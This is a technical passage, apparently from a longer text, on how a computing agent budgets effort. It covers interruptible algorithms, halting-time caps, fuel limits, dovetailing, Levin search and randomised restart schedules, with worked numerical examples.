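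Russell and Zilberstein also showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it for 1 second, then restarts it for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the answer from the longest finished run. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. For example, the fifth run would finish at 31 seconds, so an agent interrupted just before then has only the answer from the 8-second run. In general, an interruption just before the run of length 2^(i+1) finishes comes after almost 2^(i+2) − 1 seconds, when the longest finished run is 2^i seconds. The ratio of elapsed time to the length of that run is always below 4 and approaches 4 as the runs get longer.

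This worst-case ratio is called the acceleration ratio. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes it as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions, in which a computer four times as fast can make up for not knowing the deadline. If each run is *a* times as long as the last, the ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1), which is 4 for *a* = 2 and 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3.

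Irregular schedules can't beat 4 either. Take a schedule in which every run is longer than the last, and let S_i be the total time when run i finishes, so that run i lasts S_i − S_(i−1). To keep the ratio down to r, the schedule must satisfy S_(i+1) ≤ r(S_i − S_(i−1)). Write g_i for S_(i+1)/S_i, the factor by which the total grows. Dividing by S_i gives g_i ≤ r(1 − 1/g_(i−1)), and therefore

g_i − g_(i−1) ≤ r − (g_(i−1) + r/g_(i−1)) ≤ r − 2√r,

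because x + r/x is never less than 2√r. If r is below 4, then r − 2√r is negative, so the growth factor falls by at least a fixed amount with every run and eventually drops below 1. But the total time can't shrink, so no such schedule exists.

The factor of four applies to run time, and the resulting loss of quality depends on the profile. If a run of t seconds gives a quality of 1 − e^(−0.1t), then just before 31 seconds the agent's longest finished run is 8 seconds, which gives 0.55, while a single 31-second run would have given 0.95. Just before 127 seconds, its longest finished run is 32 seconds, which gives 0.96, and a single run could have added only 0.04.

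### Using a forecast of the deadline

An agent with a forecast of when it will be interrupted can schedule its runs so that one ends exactly then. If each run is twice as long as the last and the forecast is right, the total time is 2 times the length of the longest finished run, instead of up to 4 times. Angelopoulos and Simon (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, give the general trade-off for runs that grow by a factor a. The ratio of total time to longest finished run is a/(a − 1) if the forecast is right and a²/(a − 1) at worst. Quadrupling the runs, for example, gives ratios of 1.33 and 5.33.

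These schedules are fragile, because an interruption slightly before the forecast time wastes the longest run. The agent can guard against this by finishing that run 10% before the forecast time. With doubling, this raises the factor for a correct forecast from 2 to 2.22, but an interruption up to 10% early no longer wastes the run. Infinitely many schedules have a worst case of 4, and Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, show how to choose among them. One of their criteria takes a probability distribution for the interruption and averages over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, so a cautious agent can give them more weight.

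Forecasts can also change while the agent works. Angelopoulos and Simon recompute the rest of the schedule whenever a run finishes and a new forecast arrives. To keep the worst case at 4, the total length of the agent's runs so far must never exceed twice the length of the last one.

Researchers have studied randomness mostly in a related problem called online bidding. A program needs an unknown amount of time, and the agent runs it from scratch for longer and longer periods until it finishes. The agent is judged by the ratio of its total running time to the time the program needed. If each run is twice as long as the last, the worst-case ratio is again 4. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (2026) analyses schedules in which the first run has a random length and each later run is r times as long as the one before. For r = 2, the expected ratio is at most 2.89 whatever time the program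 needs, although an unlucky starting length can still give a ratio of 4. For r = e, the expected ratio is at most e, or about 2.72, which is the best possible bound, but an unlucky starting length can give a ratio of 4.30.

Randomness helps even more when the agent has a forecast. In *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) derive, for nearly all cases, the best possible trade-off between performance when the forecast is right and when it is wrong. If the agent accepts an expected computing time of up to 4 times the minimum when the forecast is wrong, their formula gives an expected 1.20 times the minimum when it is right. Under the same limit, the best schedule without randomness takes 2 times the minimum when the forecast is right.

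### Watching the answer improve

An agent that fixes its stopping time in advance ignores what it could learn during the run. Suppose each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the answer's value, and the answer's quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), with k = 0.2 on half of all problems and k = 0.02 on the rest. If the agent can't tell which kind of problem it has and must choose a time beforehand, its best choice is 5.8 seconds, for an average net value of 0.17. If it can check the answer after one second, it should continue to about 8 seconds when the quality is 0.18 and stop immediately when it is 0.02, which raises the average net value to 0.23.

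The agent usually can't observe the quality of its answer because it doesn't know the right one, so it needs something else to monitor. The program that advised doctors about ventilators, part of the Protos project of Horvitz and colleagues at Stanford, monitored the distance between its upper and lower limits.

The variables in its medical model influence one another along loops, which makes exact calculation slow. In one version of the method, the program picked five variables that break all the loops and fixed them at every combination of their possible values. That left 144 simpler problems, which took about 12 seconds each on a computer of the time, or 29 minutes in all. The program solved the problems for the most probable combinations first. At every stage, it calculated limits on the final probability from the most and the least that the unsolved problems could add.

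In a typical case, the distance between the limits halved about every 36 seconds, or every three subproblems. At that rate, the limits would be about three percentage points apart after three minutes. The controller alternated between narrowing the limits and calculating the expected value of further computation, and it recommended an action once that value was no longer positive. For this calculation, it assumed that the final probability was equally likely to be anywhere between the current limits.

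The bet from the previous section shows how such a check works. Suppose the bet now depends on an event whose exact probability takes a long calculation to find. The agent should accept if that probability is above 2/3. If the agent knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 1, it would accept, but there is a one in three chance that the exact figure is below 2/3. In those cases declining would save 2.5 on average, so finishing the calculation is worth 0.83. When the limits narrow to 0.6 and 0.9, finishing is worth 0.22. At 0.7 and 0.8 it is worth nothing, because the agent should accept at any probability in that range.

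In the Protos tests, the method achieved a large fraction of the value of a complete, instantaneous calculation long before the calculation finished. Horvitz and colleagues call these results preliminary. They updated the model with one piece of medical evidence at a time and used sample estimates of how good or bad each outcome would be, so the tests did not show how the program would perform with real patients. They also warn that calculating the value of further computation during an emergency can take significant time.

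### When there is no partial answer

A program that evaluates a predicate answers yes or no, and may have produced neither if it is stopped early. Dean and Boddy call this kind of profile "one-shot improvement", where the quality is 0 until the program finishes at some time τ and then jumps to its full value. Each second before the last adds nothing, so an agent following the marginal rule would wrongly stop immediately, just as the myopic agent refused to compute either half of "A xor B".

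The agent should instead compare running the program to the end with not running it. In the original bet, an exact answer was worth 6. If each second of computation reduces the payoff by 0.5, the run is worthwhile if it takes less than 12 seconds. An agent that mistakenly starts a 15-second run and discovers its length after 10 seconds should still finish, because the remaining 5 seconds reduce the payoff by only 2.5 and the first 10 can't be recovered. This comparison requires knowing τ, which an agent often doesn't.

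If the unfinished run provides evidence about the answer, the agent can use a probability in place of a measure of the answer's quality. How useful this is depends on the program. For example, if trial division up to a million finds no divisor of a random number near 10^300, the number has a one in 28 chance of being prime. Continuing to a billion takes a thousand times as many divisions and raises that chance only to about one in 19.

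Rabin's random test is much better suited to early stopping. Suppose that wrongly accepting a composite number would cost a million times as much as one round of the test. After r passes, the chance that the number is composite is at most about 690/4^r, and another round would catch at least three-quarters of the remaining composites. If the agent treats these limits as exact, another round is worthwhile as long as

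0.75 × 690/4^r > 1/1,000,000.

This is still true after 14 rounds but not after 15, so the agent stops at 15. Each round is worth less than the one before, so the agent doesn't need to look further ahead. If each round took four times as much computation, the agent would stop one round sooner.

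## How long should an agent run a program that may never stop?

A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture may never stop, unlike a primality test, which is guaranteed to end. An agent that runs such a search has to decide when to give up and what to believe about the program afterwards.

### What a long run tells the agent

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay) describes a toy machine with eight programs, each three bits long. Two halt after 1 step, one each after 8, 14, 15 and 16 steps, and two never halt. An agent that picks a program at random and watches it run should revise its beliefs as follows.

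| Steps so far | Programs still running | Number of these that will halt | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The chance of halting never rises during a run, because programs leave the group only by halting. It falls at a rate that depends on the running times of the programs that halt. The agent learns nothing between steps 2 and 7, because no program halts then.

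After 16 steps the agent can be certain that a program still running will never halt, but only because someone has worked out which programs halt. No algorithm can calculate the longest halting time for every length of program on a general-purpose machine. If one could, an agent could decide whether any given program halts by running it for that long, and Turing's theorem rules this out.

Mathematicians have found the longest time that some very small machines can run before halting. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules with one row for each of its "states". In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states and two symbols can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. The maximum, S(n), is called the busy beaver function. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the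 fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. If any such five-state machine is still running after that many steps, it will never halt.

Proving that machines never stop was harder than running them. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the record-holder in 1989, but to show that no halting machine runs longer, the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and prove that the non-halting ones never stop. One of the non-halting machines takes more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. Among six-state machines that halt, the longest known run is longer than a power tower of 2s (2^2^2 and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 2s.

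A perfect cap exists for every size of machine, but the agent usually can't find it or couldn't wait that long, so it has to use a cap that is probably long enough.

### A cap from a prior over running times

Calude and Stay assume that the agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible running time. The prior has to be computable, so that for any k the agent can calculate a time T for which the probabilities of all longer running times add up to less than 2^(−k). They conclude that if a program has not halted by T, the probability that it ever will is below 2^(−k).

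The argument works because no probability distribution can spread evenly over infinitely many times. The probabilities of very long times have to shrink towards zero, so the agent can add up the prior from the first step onwards until less than 2^(−k) of the total probability is left.

All the information about when programs halt therefore comes from the prior. In Calude and Stay's example, the probability of time i is proportional to 2^(−i) divided by the running time of the i-th program in a list, or zero if that program never halts. T is then only k plus a constant that depends on the machine. To get the probability below one in a million, the agent needs k = 20, so it would give up after 20 steps plus the constant, which would work very badly for most real software.

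D'Abramo (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, starts from different assumptions and gets a very different cap. A program can count its own steps and print the total, so D'Abramo estimates how large a number a k-bit program is likely to print, and concludes that a k-bit program that halts will almost certainly do so within 2^(k+51) steps. For a 100-bit program, that is about 3 × 10^45 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need billions of times the age of the universe to run them.

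D'Abramo also gives a program that breaks this rule. It reads a number n, counts to 2^(n+1) − 2 and stops. If n is a million, n takes about 20 bits to write, and the instructions take some fixed number of bits c. The cap is then about 2^(71+c) steps, but the program runs for more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

The choice of machine matters as well. Calude and Stay point out that someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, or one that wastes a huge number of steps on every simple operation. On a more natural machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to the hypothesis is 7,780 bits long. They thought it hopeless to run such a program up to the threshold, because the threshold grows exponentially with the program's length. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original one, shows that this program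 never halts, without anyone having to run it.

Another result from Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, doesn't need a prior. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. Most numbers much larger than 2^N have no description that short, so a program that has already run for a very long time can halt only at one of a few special times. Calude and Desfontaines use this to set a cap on running time. A program that reaches the cap either never halts or has a halting time in a set that makes up less than a fraction 1/s of the whole numbers. They describe this as a probability of more than 1 − 1/s, "according to density", that the program never halts.

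But the rarity of these times is not evidence that the program won't halt at one of them. Powers of two are also rare among the whole numbers, yet a program can be designed to halt at one.

### A cap from a sample of running times

An agent with no good prior could instead measure how long programs take. Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, still require the agent to choose a distribution of running times, although they suggest testing it against samples. Their later method, which Calude and Dumitrescu present in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, uses only the sample:

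1. Choose the largest share ε of halting programs that the cap may cut off, a precision λ smaller than ε, and an acceptable chance δ of drawing a misleading sample.
2. Calculate the sample size N = ln(1/δ)/(2λ²), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and round it up.
3. Draw N halting programs at random, run each until it stops and record how long it took.
4. Sort the times from shortest to longest and take the one at rank N(1 − ε + λ), rounded up. This is the cap T.
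5. Run any new program for up to T steps. If it hasn't halted by then, declare that it never will.

For an error of 0.005, a precision of 0.001 and 99% confidence, N is 2,302,586 and the rank is 2,293,376. About 0.4% of the sampled programs come after that rank. The agent aims for 0.4% instead of 0.5% because the sample might understate the true share by up to 0.1 percentage points.

Calude and Dumitrescu's table lists sample sizes and ranks for several such choices. A rank is a position in a list, not a number of steps, though they call it a "temporal bound" and describe it as "reasonably small". They report no running times, so the program at rank 2,293,376 could have taken fifty steps or 10^50.

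The agent could get the same guarantee from far fewer programs. Suppose it draws 919 halting programs and uses the longest running time among them as its cap. The chance that more than 0.5% of all halting programs would outlast that cap is at most 0.995^919, just under 1%. The larger sample avoids an unnecessarily long cap, since the slowest of 919 programs may be extremely slow.

Drawing the sample is harder than choosing its size. The agent can't pick programs at random and wait for them all to halt, because some never will. In Calude and Dumitrescu's method, the agent runs many programs in parallel and collects them as they halt. In one version, it sets a time limit and uses whatever has halted by then. This leaves out the slow programs that the cap is meant to allow for. Every running time in the sample is below the limit, so the cap is too, however long the unfinished programs would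 have taken.

### The chance that a running program will halt

Even with a fair sample, ε is only the share of halting programs that the cap cuts off. An agent whose program has just reached the cap wants to know something else, which is the chance that this program would eventually halt. Let h be the share of all programs that halt and s the share of halting programs that outlast the cap. By Bayes' rule,

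P(halts | still running) = hs / (hs + 1 − h).

Suppose 1% of halting programs outlast the cap. If half of all programs halt, then out of 10,000 programs, 5,000 halt, 50 of them after the cap, and 5,000 never halt. A program still running at the cap has a 50 in 5,050 chance of halting, or about 1%. If 99% of programs halt, 99 halt after the cap and 100 never halt, so the chance is 99 in 199, or about 50%.

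| Share of all programs that halt | Chance that a program still running at the cap will halt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

If 99% of programs halt, the agent would need a cap so long that only one in 9,800 halting programs would run past it. A program still running at that cap would then have a 1% chance of eventually halting.

Calude and Stay's bound has the same gap, because their prior covers only finite running times. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the program never halting, and 2^(−10), which is about 1/1,000, to it halting after T. If the program is still running at T, these two possibilities are about equally likely, so the chance that it will halt is about 50% rather than 1/1,000.

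The agent doesn't need to know h in advance if it has a reliable figure for s. It can run a random sample of all programs up to the cap and count the share r that are still running. The share that has halted, 1 − r, equals h(1 − s), which gives h, and Bayes' rule becomes

P(halts | still running) = s(1 − r) / (r(1 − s)).

If s is 1% and half the programs are still running, the chance is 1%. If only 2% are still running, it is 49%.

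*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (Zenil, 2012) gives real running times for all 7,529,536 Turing machines with three states and two symbols. About 29% halt, half of those at the first step. After five steps, 2% of the halting machines are still running. Because most machines never halt, a machine still running after five steps has only a 0.8% chance of halting. After ten steps, the chance is 0.02%. The true figures must be slightly higher, because halting machines of this size can run for up to 21 steps, S(3), but Zenil's table ends at 14 and counts the slower ones as never halting.

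### Why no method works for programs in general

Three-state machines are few enough to check exhaustively. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, ask how well any algorithm can determine whether programs halt as the programs get longer. They study "optimal" machines, which need programs about as short as possible. Compared with any other machine, an optimal machine's shortest program for an output is at most a fixed number of bits longer, whatever the output. An algorithm's error rate at length n is the share of programs of up to n bits for which it gives a wrong answer or no answer.

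They prove that every algorithm's error rate stays above some positive number once n is large enough. This number may be smaller for better algorithms. There is also a positive level, the same for all algorithms, that every algorithm's error rate reaches or exceeds at infinitely many n. Both results also hold for algorithms that make random choices.

The proof uses H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run every program of up to n bits in parallel until H of them had halted. They would then know that the rest never halt, and could find a string that none of the programs outputs. That string has no description of n bits or fewer on this machine. Since H is enough to find it, H can't have a description much shorter than n bits either.

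Now suppose that an algorithm misclassifies one program in 2^d. The number of programs it classifies as halting will differ from H by at most about 2^(n−d). One could then describe H by giving the algorithm, the value of d and a correction of about n − d bits. If d is large, this description would be shorter than any description of H can be. So d can't grow without limit, which means the error rate can't approach zero.

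The same method shows that the share of programs that halt has no limit as n grows. Any computable sequence of estimates for that share is, from some point on, always wrong by at least some fixed amount. An agent that faces random programs on such a machine therefore can't calculate h to arbitrary accuracy, and it can't calculate a perfect cap either.

Bienvenu and colleagues also work out how long an agent would have to wait. Let BB(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits on the optimal machine. This is another version of the busy beaver function, with size measured in bits instead of states. The agent has to wait about BB(k) steps, give or take a small correction to k, for the number of halting programs still running to fall to 2^(n−k), a fraction 2^(−k) of 2^n. For example, after BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) halting programs are still running.

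BB grows faster than any function that a program can compute. Halving the error adds one step to the cap in Calude and Stay's example, but here it raises the cap to roughly the next value of BB. That value can be far larger, as the jump from S(4) = 107 to S(5) = 47,176,870 suggests.

These limits depend on how programs are written down. Bienvenu and colleagues cite an earlier result that an algorithm can correctly determine whether they halt for almost all Turing machines whose tape ends on one side, because most of these machines quickly fall off that end.

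### Two kinds of average

Calude and Dumitrescu say an agent can make the error as small as it likes, while Bienvenu and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how small it can get. The two results are compatible because they average over different things.

Calude and Dumitrescu count errors only among halting programs, and they use one fixed distribution over those programs. In any such distribution, almost all the probability falls on some finite set of programs. A finite set of halting programs has a longest running time, so there is always a cap that covers 99.5% of the probability. Their distribution also depends on the order in which a search finds halting programs, and a search that runs programs in parallel tends to find the fast ones first.

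Bienvenu and colleagues count errors among all programs of up to n bits, weighting each program equally, and then let n grow. About half of these programs are exactly n bits long, for any n. The share of programs that the agent has studied therefore shrinks towards zero, however many it has studied, and a cap based on them eventually fails for too many of the others.

Their theorem also implies that no program can take any n and draw a fair sample, with equal chances, from the halting programs of up to n bits. If an agent could do this, it could follow Calude and Dumitrescu's steps to find a cap for each length and make its error rate as low as it liked at every length. The theorem rules this out even for algorithms that make random choices.

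### What an agent can conclude about ordinary programs

An agent can do much better than these limits suggest on programs that people write, because those programs are not random strings of bits. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. The models had to judge from the code alone whether each program halts on every input. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.98 for programs that halt and 0.97 for those that don't, on a scale with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

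In that collection, 65.6% of the programs halt on every input. If the same share of runs halted, and 1% of those outlasted the cap, a run still going at the cap would have a 1.9% chance of finishing. But the competition deliberately includes faulty programs, and it counts a program as non-halting if it runs forever on even one input. The share of runs that halt may be much higher in everyday software. If it is 99.9%, and 1% of those runs again outlast the cap, a run still going at the cap has a 91% chance of finishing, so the agent should conclude that the program is probably slow rather than stuck.

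An agent with records of similar programs can often decide when to stop running a program without knowing whether it would ever halt. It only has to judge whether running the program a little longer is worthwhile. Suppose the agent draws one of Zenil's three-state machines at random, gains 6 if the machine halts while the agent is running it, and loses 0.05 for each step. The machine has a 14% chance of halting at the first step. If it hasn't halted earlier, the chance is 0.98% at the fifth step and 0.38% at the sixth. The agent's expected gain from the fifth step is therefore 0.059, more than the 0.05 it loses, but from the sixth it is only 0.023. The chance keeps falling after that, so the agent should stop after five steps.

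The agent can learn from what a program is doing as well as from how long it has been running. Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine called Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces the current number x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

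To follow its progress, the agent can keep a score that rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the score drops below zero. If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, the chance x that the score ever falls 1 below its present level satisfies

x = 1/2 + x³/2.

The first term is the chance that the next number is odd, and the second is the chance that it is even and the score then eventually falls by 3. The solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, so each extra point on the score multiplies the chance of halting by about 0.618. For a score of more than a billion, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at ((√5 − 1)/2)^1,073,720,885, or about 10^(−224,394,395).

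In 2025 nobody had yet proved that Antihydra runs forever, but if the coin-toss model is right, an agent could safely bet at almost any odds that it does. The model is the weak point because it treats the numbers as random, though they follow a fixed rule. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this kind can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does.

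## How can an agent keep one sub-question from using the whole budget?

An agent's question often breaks into several smaller ones, and each may involve a program that is slow or never halts. If the agent works on them in order with no limits, the first could use the whole budget. To prevent this, the agent has to track how much computation it uses as it works and limit how much each sub-question can use.

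### Counting effort

An agent can limit a sub-question by seconds, steps or tokens. Seconds matter most when there is a deadline, but the same program takes longer on a slow or busy machine, so a run that finishes within its limit today may exceed it tomorrow. Step counts are repeatable, but they are a fair measure only if all steps take about the same time, and multiplying a pair of million-digit numbers, for example, takes far longer than adding two small ones.

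Programmers often enforce a step limit with a counter known as "fuel" or "gas". For each operation, the software running the program subtracts an amount that depends on the operation, and it stops the run when too little remains for the next one. Ethereum, a network of computers that run shared programs, works this way. Under its original rules, an addition uses 3 units of gas and saving a new value permanently uses 20,000.

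When one program calls another, it passes on some of its fuel, and whatever the second program uses comes out of the first program's total. Total use therefore stays within the budget however deep the calls go, even if two programs keep calling each other. The calling program should keep some fuel so that it can act on the answer. Since 2016, Ethereum has let a program pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining fuel (gas). After 100 nested calls, up to 21% of the original amount can still reach the innermost program.

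### Why running out must mean "unknown"

With fuel, every program halts, even one that would otherwise run forever. But a predicate can now return yes, return no, or run out of fuel.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a 300-digit number n has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and trial division runs out of fuel after trying every number up to a million. The program should then return "unknown", because the agent would take "no" to mean that n is prime. Any program that uses the result should also treat it as unknown. If a statement is unknown, so is its negation. If B is unknown, "A and B" is false when A is false and unknown when A is true. When the agent has to act on an unknown result, it can use an estimate instead, such as the earlier figure of one in 28 for the chance that a random n is prime.

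Vaelii's *Resource-bounded / anytime inference*, the documentation for a program that answers queries from stored facts and rules, describes one way to report whether a search was cut short. Each result comes with a status: "complete" if the search covered everything, "timeout" if time ran out, or "capped" if the search reached the maximum number of results. If the search is incomplete, the caller also gets a function that resumes it. The ordinary yes-or-no function can't return a status, so when time runs out it returns an error instead of a misleading "no".

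The software Vaelii has a time limit, but its ordinary search checks the clock only between solutions, so the search for a single solution can run far past the deadline. Users can guard against this by excluding in advance the kinds of reasoning that take a lot of computation. Vaelii also doesn't divide effort between branches of a proof, so one unproductive branch can use the whole budget.

### Splitting the budget in advance

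An agent can give the first sub-question half the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many sub-questions arise, but later sub-questions get very little. From a budget of a million steps, the tenth gets 976 and the twentieth gets less than one. If the tenth needs 1,000 steps, the agent needs a total budget of 1,024,000.

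The agent can make the shares shrink more slowly by giving sub-question k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the first three get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These shares also add up to no more than 1, because each equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the terms cancel. The tenth sub-question now gets 9,090 steps and the twentieth gets 2,380. If the list is endless, the agent can't give every sub-question k a share of at least 1/k, or even a fixed fraction of 1/k, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

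Both rules leave steps unused if an early sub-question turns out to be easy. The agent can instead give each sub-question half of the remaining steps. If the first uses only 100 of its 500,000 steps, the second can then use 499,950 instead of 250,000. Earlier sub-questions still get larger shares, so the agent should start with the ones whose answers are most likely to change its decision.

### Adjusting effort while reasoning

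The computer scientist Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, for an agent that never has enough knowledge or time. Each task in NARS has a priority and a durability, both between 0 and 1. The system repeatedly picks a task at random, favouring those with high priority, and does one short step of inference on it. The task's priority then falls at a rate that depends on its durability. If two tasks have priorities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is initially about four times as likely to be picked.

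A task's share of processing time in NARS depends on the other tasks the system is working on, so it shrinks when new ones arrive. One task can't monopolize the system for long, because each step is short and priorities fall over time. But no task is guaranteed enough steps to finish, so the system reports the best answer it has found so far and may revise it later.

*Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, describes PLN, a system that borrows some ideas from NARS but bases its reasoning on probability. To answer a question, PLN can look for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, then treat the rule's premises as new questions. In ordinary logic, the search can stop at the first proof. In PLN, a chain of uncertain steps may provide only weak evidence, so the system looks for several chains and combines them. It therefore has to decide how much more effort to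 spend improving an answer it already has, which the book calls "effort management".

PLN chooses which rule to try next using a method based on the bandit problem. It gives each rule it hasn't yet tried on a question a starting probability of being useful, which can come from the rule's record elsewhere. Hay and colleagues' objection to bandit methods applies here, because trying an unpromising rule uses computation but does no other harm. Goertzel and colleagues say that their methods adequately control the growing number of possible inferences only in fairly simple cases.

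PLN can get a truth value in more than one way. For the statement that whales share the properties of fish, the book describes both inference from other statements and "direct evaluation", in which the system uses stored knowledge to sample properties of whales and estimate how far fish have each one. OpenCog, an open-source project related to PLN, also allows a predicate to get its truth value by running ordinary program code. An agent built this way could choose between exact evaluation and inference for the same statement.

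### Giving every program a share of the time

Sometimes the agent has many programs that might answer a question but doesn't know which is fast. It can alternate between them, a method called dovetailing. In the first round it runs one step of program 1, in the second round one step each of programs 1 and 2, in the third one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, even if others never halt.

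The disadvantage is that each program's share of the time shrinks as the agent adds more programs. If program 10 needs a million steps, it finishes in round 1,000,009, by which time the agent has done about 500 billion steps in all. If program 10 instead had a fixed share of 1/1,024 of the time, it would finish after about a billion steps in all.

In 1973 Leonid Levin used fixed shares to design a search method that is, in one sense, nearly as fast as the best possible program. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding two numbers whose product is n. The method runs all possible programs and gives each ℓ-bit program a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time. If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. So if an ℓ-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, the agent will have a solution after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total.

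The agent can avoid keeping an unlimited number of paused programs in memory by working in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, giving each ℓ-bit program 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so phases 1 through i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). An ℓ-bit program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase where 2^(i−ℓ) is at least t, and by the end of that phase the agent has used fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps across all programs.

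The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin's search takes only a constant factor longer than any given program. But if the best program is 100 bits long, that factor is about 10^30.

Levin's search also needs a way to recognise a correct answer, and a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't provide one. If the question is whether n is composite, a tiny program that immediately prints "yes" would finish first even when n is prime. The agent has to ask for something it can check, such as a divisor of n other than 1 and n.

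Fixed shares are more practical when there are only a few methods to try. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) proves a bound for an agent that splits its time among several schedules for running a randomised program. If a schedule gets a share r of the time, the average total time is at most 1/r times what that schedule would take alone. An agent that can't decide between two schedules can therefore give each half the time and take, on average, at most twice as long as the better one would alone.

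### Restarting a randomised program

Suppose a program makes random choices and always gives the right answer, but its running time varies. It takes 1 step with probability 0.1 and 1,000 steps otherwise, so it averages about 900 steps. If the agent stops it after one step and restarts it with new random choices, each attempt has a 10% chance of finishing, so the agent needs ten attempts on average, or 10 steps.

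Let T be the running time of one attempt and F(t) the probability that it is at most t. If the agent uses a cap of t every time, the average total is

f(t) = E[T | T ≤ t] + t × (1 − F(t))/F(t).

The first term is the average length of a successful attempt. The second is the average time the agent spends on failed ones, since it fails (1 − F(t))/F(t) times on average and each failure takes t. In the example, f(1) = 1 + 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 10.

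Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the agent knows the distribution of running times, its best strategy is to use the cap that minimises f(t) on every attempt. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* that the best cap stays the same from one attempt to the next because, after a failure, the agent is back where it started and has learned nothing new about the distribution.

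If the agent doesn't know the distribution, it can use the universal sequence that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman designed:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the sequence, the agent repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. After the first cap of 4, it has used a cap of 1 four times, a cap of 2 twice and a cap of 4 once, for a total of four steps at each size. It always divides its time about equally among the sizes it has tried. The agent wastes the time it spends on sizes other than the best one, and the number of sizes grows with the logarithm of the total time.

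This logarithm arises because the agent doesn't know the distribution. In Scaman's statement of the result, if the best fixed cap gives an average of L steps, the universal sequence averages at most 192 × L × (log₂ L + 5). For any fixed sequence of caps, there is also a distribution for which the average is at least (L log₂ L)/8, so no sequence can avoid the logarithm in every case. The upper limit is very loose. In the example, where L is 10, it is about 16,000 steps, but the actual average is 17.

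Ashur and Har-Peled propose a simpler method that picks each cap at random, choosing a cap of t with probability proportional to 1/t². Many computers can use it at once without coordinating. The table compares it with other methods on three programs: the one in the example, a version of it whose slow runs never stop, and one that always takes 1,000 steps.

| Caps | 1 step (10%) or 1,000 (90%) | 1 step (10%) or never stops (90%) | Always 1,000 steps |
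|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | infinite | 1,000 |
| Always 1 | 10 | 10 | never finishes |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 715 | infinite | 2,023 |
| Universal sequence | 17 | 17 | 11,240 |
| Random | 47 | infinite | about 8,500 |

Doubling the cap after every failure barely helps the first program. Each attempt has a 90% chance of failing, and the next one can take twice as long, so each further attempt adds, on average, 1.8 times as much time as the one before. If the slow runs never stop, the average total time is infinite.

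Slower growth avoids this problem. Scaman shows that if the agent multiplies the cap by 1/(1 − q/2) after each failure, the average total running time is at most 4/q times the time within which a share q of runs finish. For q = 0.1, the cap grows by about 5% after each failure, and the average in the example is at most 40 steps. For q = 1/2, the cap grows by a third, and the average is at most eight times the median running time. The agent still has to choose q.

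The random method has an infinite average in the second column because very large caps are rare, but not rare enough to keep the average cap finite. Ashur and Har-Peled guarantee a good average only with high probability, which leaves out the cases where the agent draws an extremely large cap.

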